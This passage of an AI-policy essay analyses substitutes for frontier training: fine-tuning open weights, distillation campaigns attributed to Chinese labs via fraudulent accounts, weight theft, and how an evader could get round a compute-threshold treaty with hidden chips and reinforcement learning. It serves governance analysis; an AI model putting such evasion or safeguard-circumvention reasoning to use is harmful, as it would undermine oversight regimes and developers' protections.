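An average also hides large differences between skills. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best models at hacking. On a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

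Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. For someone who wants a hacking tool, a model well behind the frontier may be good enough. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader in cyber tasks, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The institute's earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

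### What adapting a model costs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Training a model the size of Covenant-72B on another billion tokens takes about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This is less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it. Sixteen H100s could do it in about seven hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Even their draft treaty would require monitoring only for runs more than twenty times larger.

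Teaching a model to reason better takes far more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the original pretraining. For a model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the amount at which the draft treaty's ban begins.

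Free weights may also save a shrinking share of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training comes to take up most of a developer's budget, it can't keep growing that much faster, but someone who downloads a pretrained model will still have to pay for more than half of the work needed to match the frontier.

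### The accusations of large-scale copying

American developers have complained about unauthorized distillation since early 2025, when OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's o1 to help build its R1 model. By February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all accused Chinese companies of coordinated copying, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than 16 million exchanges (requests and the model's answers) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column converts each one into a daily rate.

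| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

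Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check its counts. The totals also overstate how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Part of the traffic was therefore for serving customers, although Anthropic says both companies also used such exchanges for training.

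The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out later in 2025, and R1 had first appeared that January. DeepSeek has since updated R1 and V3, which could explain why the report lists newer models, but not why the stated period ends before those models were released.

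Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made a new accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

The accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Daily AI Bites (2026), a minor news site, reports that DeepSeek has denied intentional copying and said that V3's training data came from crawling the web. Both claims could be true even if V3 learned from American models, because the web contains a lot of their output.

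Chinese officials have been blunter. China's embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the later accusations "groundless and legally unsound".

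*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian says, correctly, that the whole industry uses distillation. He also says that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when the stronger model's owner permits it. Three months after Tian's comments, Anthropic named SenseTime as one of the seven laboratories.

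### How much ability carries over

Distillation can work very well when the same developer controls both models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT's developers could see the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible word, while an outsider normally sees only the finished text, which contains less information. Today's models can also do far more than DistilBERT's teacher could.

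The evidence on copying by outsiders is indirect. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and using software tools from fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories collected. It also says the gains can spread to subjects that the copied exchanges hardly mention, including biology and hacking. If so, Kimi K3's poor cyber results are surprising, because the US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's best widely available model.

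The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* instead treats the same results as support for the accusations, because a model built on copied answers would be strong where the copying was heavy and weak elsewhere. Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests could explain the weakness in cyber skills, since they would keep those answers out of the copied data. But Moonshot might also have put less effort into those skills. None of these tests compares the same model with and without copied data, so they can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Moonshot's own work.

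One company's behaviour suggests that developers expect distillation to help. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

### What copying costs the copier

Suppose each exchange produces 2,000 tokens and the provider charges $20 per million tokens. Both figures are assumptions, and long coding sessions use many more tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would then have cost about $6 million and produced 300 billion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on all of them would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly three months on sixteen H100s.

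This weakens Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because copying at scale requires advanced chips. On these figures, most of the computation runs on the provider's chips. If the provider's model is ten times as large as the copier's, producing the answers takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on them, since generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. The argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic says some of the laboratories also used Claude to support, and for pretraining the model that learns from the answers. A copier without the chips for pretraining would have to start from someone else's open weights.

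The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost only about $6,000 at the assumed price. If copying mattered, the large missing cost is what American developers spent training the models DeepSeek learned from.

A distiller has to keep querying a model whose owner has a strong incentive to detect it. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Most chip smuggling takes much longer to expose, though Anthropic can report only the campaigns it recognized. The immediate penalty was mild, since the accounts were easy to replace and the accused companies went on releasing models.

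The provider can also reduce the data available to distillers. EconoTimes reports that early results from Anthropic suggest its newer safeguards cut this data by 90% to 99%. Such a cut would still leave 1.5 million to 15 million of Alibaba's exchanges. The upper figure is nearly as many as Anthropic found from all three laboratories in February, so a 90% cut may still leave enough data for distillation.

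### Stolen weights

Of the three substitutes, only theft could supply a complete frontier model. The weights take up perhaps a few terabytes, and anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) summarizes five levels of security for model weights defined by the research institute RAND. They range from one that keeps out amateur hackers to one meant to withstand the world's best cyber-espionage organizations, which can have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on one operation. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to prevent anyone from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. Nevo also said that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules need to apply only to small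 groups of staff.

At $150,000 a year each, those 1,000 people would cost $150 million a year, about five times the cost of the hardware for Rahman's 34-site run. A company that had to build such an organization from scratch would do better to train its own model. A government already employs such people, so adding an AI company to their targets costs it comparatively little.

Some model weights have leaked. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum after Meta had shared it only with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. People who had been given access leaked both models, and neither model was the best of its day, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a leading developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

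The accusations against Chinese laboratories concern distillation, which people often call theft too. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo about it. A distiller uses a model's answers to train new weights, which may be much worse than the originals. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, but those parts don't make up a working model. The distillation claims are therefore not evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

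A thief gets only the version of the model that existed at the time of the theft, without the staff who know how to improve it. Selling it would be risky, because the victim could compare its behaviour with the original's. A government that wants the model for intelligence or cyberattacks loses least by keeping it private, as with a secretly trained model.

### What would remain after a general halt

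All of these substitutes require another developer to have trained a model first. Copying alone lets a developer keep up with the most capable models but not surpass them, and if everyone stopped training larger models, there would soon be nothing new to copy.

During a halt, anyone who had already downloaded open weights could keep fine-tuning them. Distillers could keep training their own models on whatever models remained available, until theirs were about as good. Theft would become more rewarding, because a stolen frontier model would remain among the best in the world for as long as the halt lasted, whereas without a halt, free models would match it in less than a year at today's pace.

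Covert pretraining therefore makes most sense under the kind of treaty that Rahman assumes, for a developer who wants a better model than any it can already get. That is much harder than crossing a legal threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman's $441 million run matches that figure only in local-equivalent compute. Its quality-adjusted compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even the $3.8 billion run reaches only 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With equally good methods, either run would therefore produce a worse model than Llama 3.1 405B, which has been free since 2024.

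An evader in that position would probably start from the best open weights and spend its hidden chips on reinforcement learning, which is easier than pretraining to spread across small sites. An authority enforcing a halt should worry about this approach at least as much as about secret pretraining. Rahman's prices don't cover it, and its cost would depend on which models people had downloaded before the halt began.

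### Compute that the thresholds leave out

A rule that counted only pretraining compute would miss most of what makes these substitutes effective. Distillation uses compute to train the stronger model, to generate its answers and to train the weaker model on them. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the last of these. The AI Act does count the generation of artificial training data, but a company that buys answers from another developer's model can't easily know how many operations it took to generate them.

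Other gains require little or no extra training. Harned describes an experiment in which six open models, each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, worked together and beat GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. It is unclear how existing thresholds would treat such a combination. Epoch AI similarly notes that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher when it could use tools, with no change in its training compute.

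Changing the threshold would not solve this. A regulator also needs to test what finished models can do, as Article 51 of the AI Act allows, and to cover models that developers give away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework did not cover open models as of August 2026. If so, the framework leaves out the cheapest and least conspicuous substitute.

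There is still a good case for counting compute. Epoch AI points out that developers decide roughly how much training compute to use before a run begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it can be compared across companies. It also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. A compute threshold can therefore identify the few developers whose models others will copy, and a regulator can ask how well those developers protect their weights and whether they should release them.

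Compute also seems to affect which country leads in AI. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. It reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, despite whatever copying took place. American companies also had a head start and more money, so the comparison doesn't prove that chips caused the lag.

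Anyone who wants to use a copied model widely also needs chips. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second on H100s running at a fifth of their full speed. A million copies working at once would need about 50,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide at one site. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that even lawful demand for such capacity is outrunning supply.

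This limit would matter much less to a small group of attackers than to a company that wanted millions of customers. On the same assumptions, the 544 chips in Rahman's 34-site run could operate about 11,000 copies of the model around the clock.
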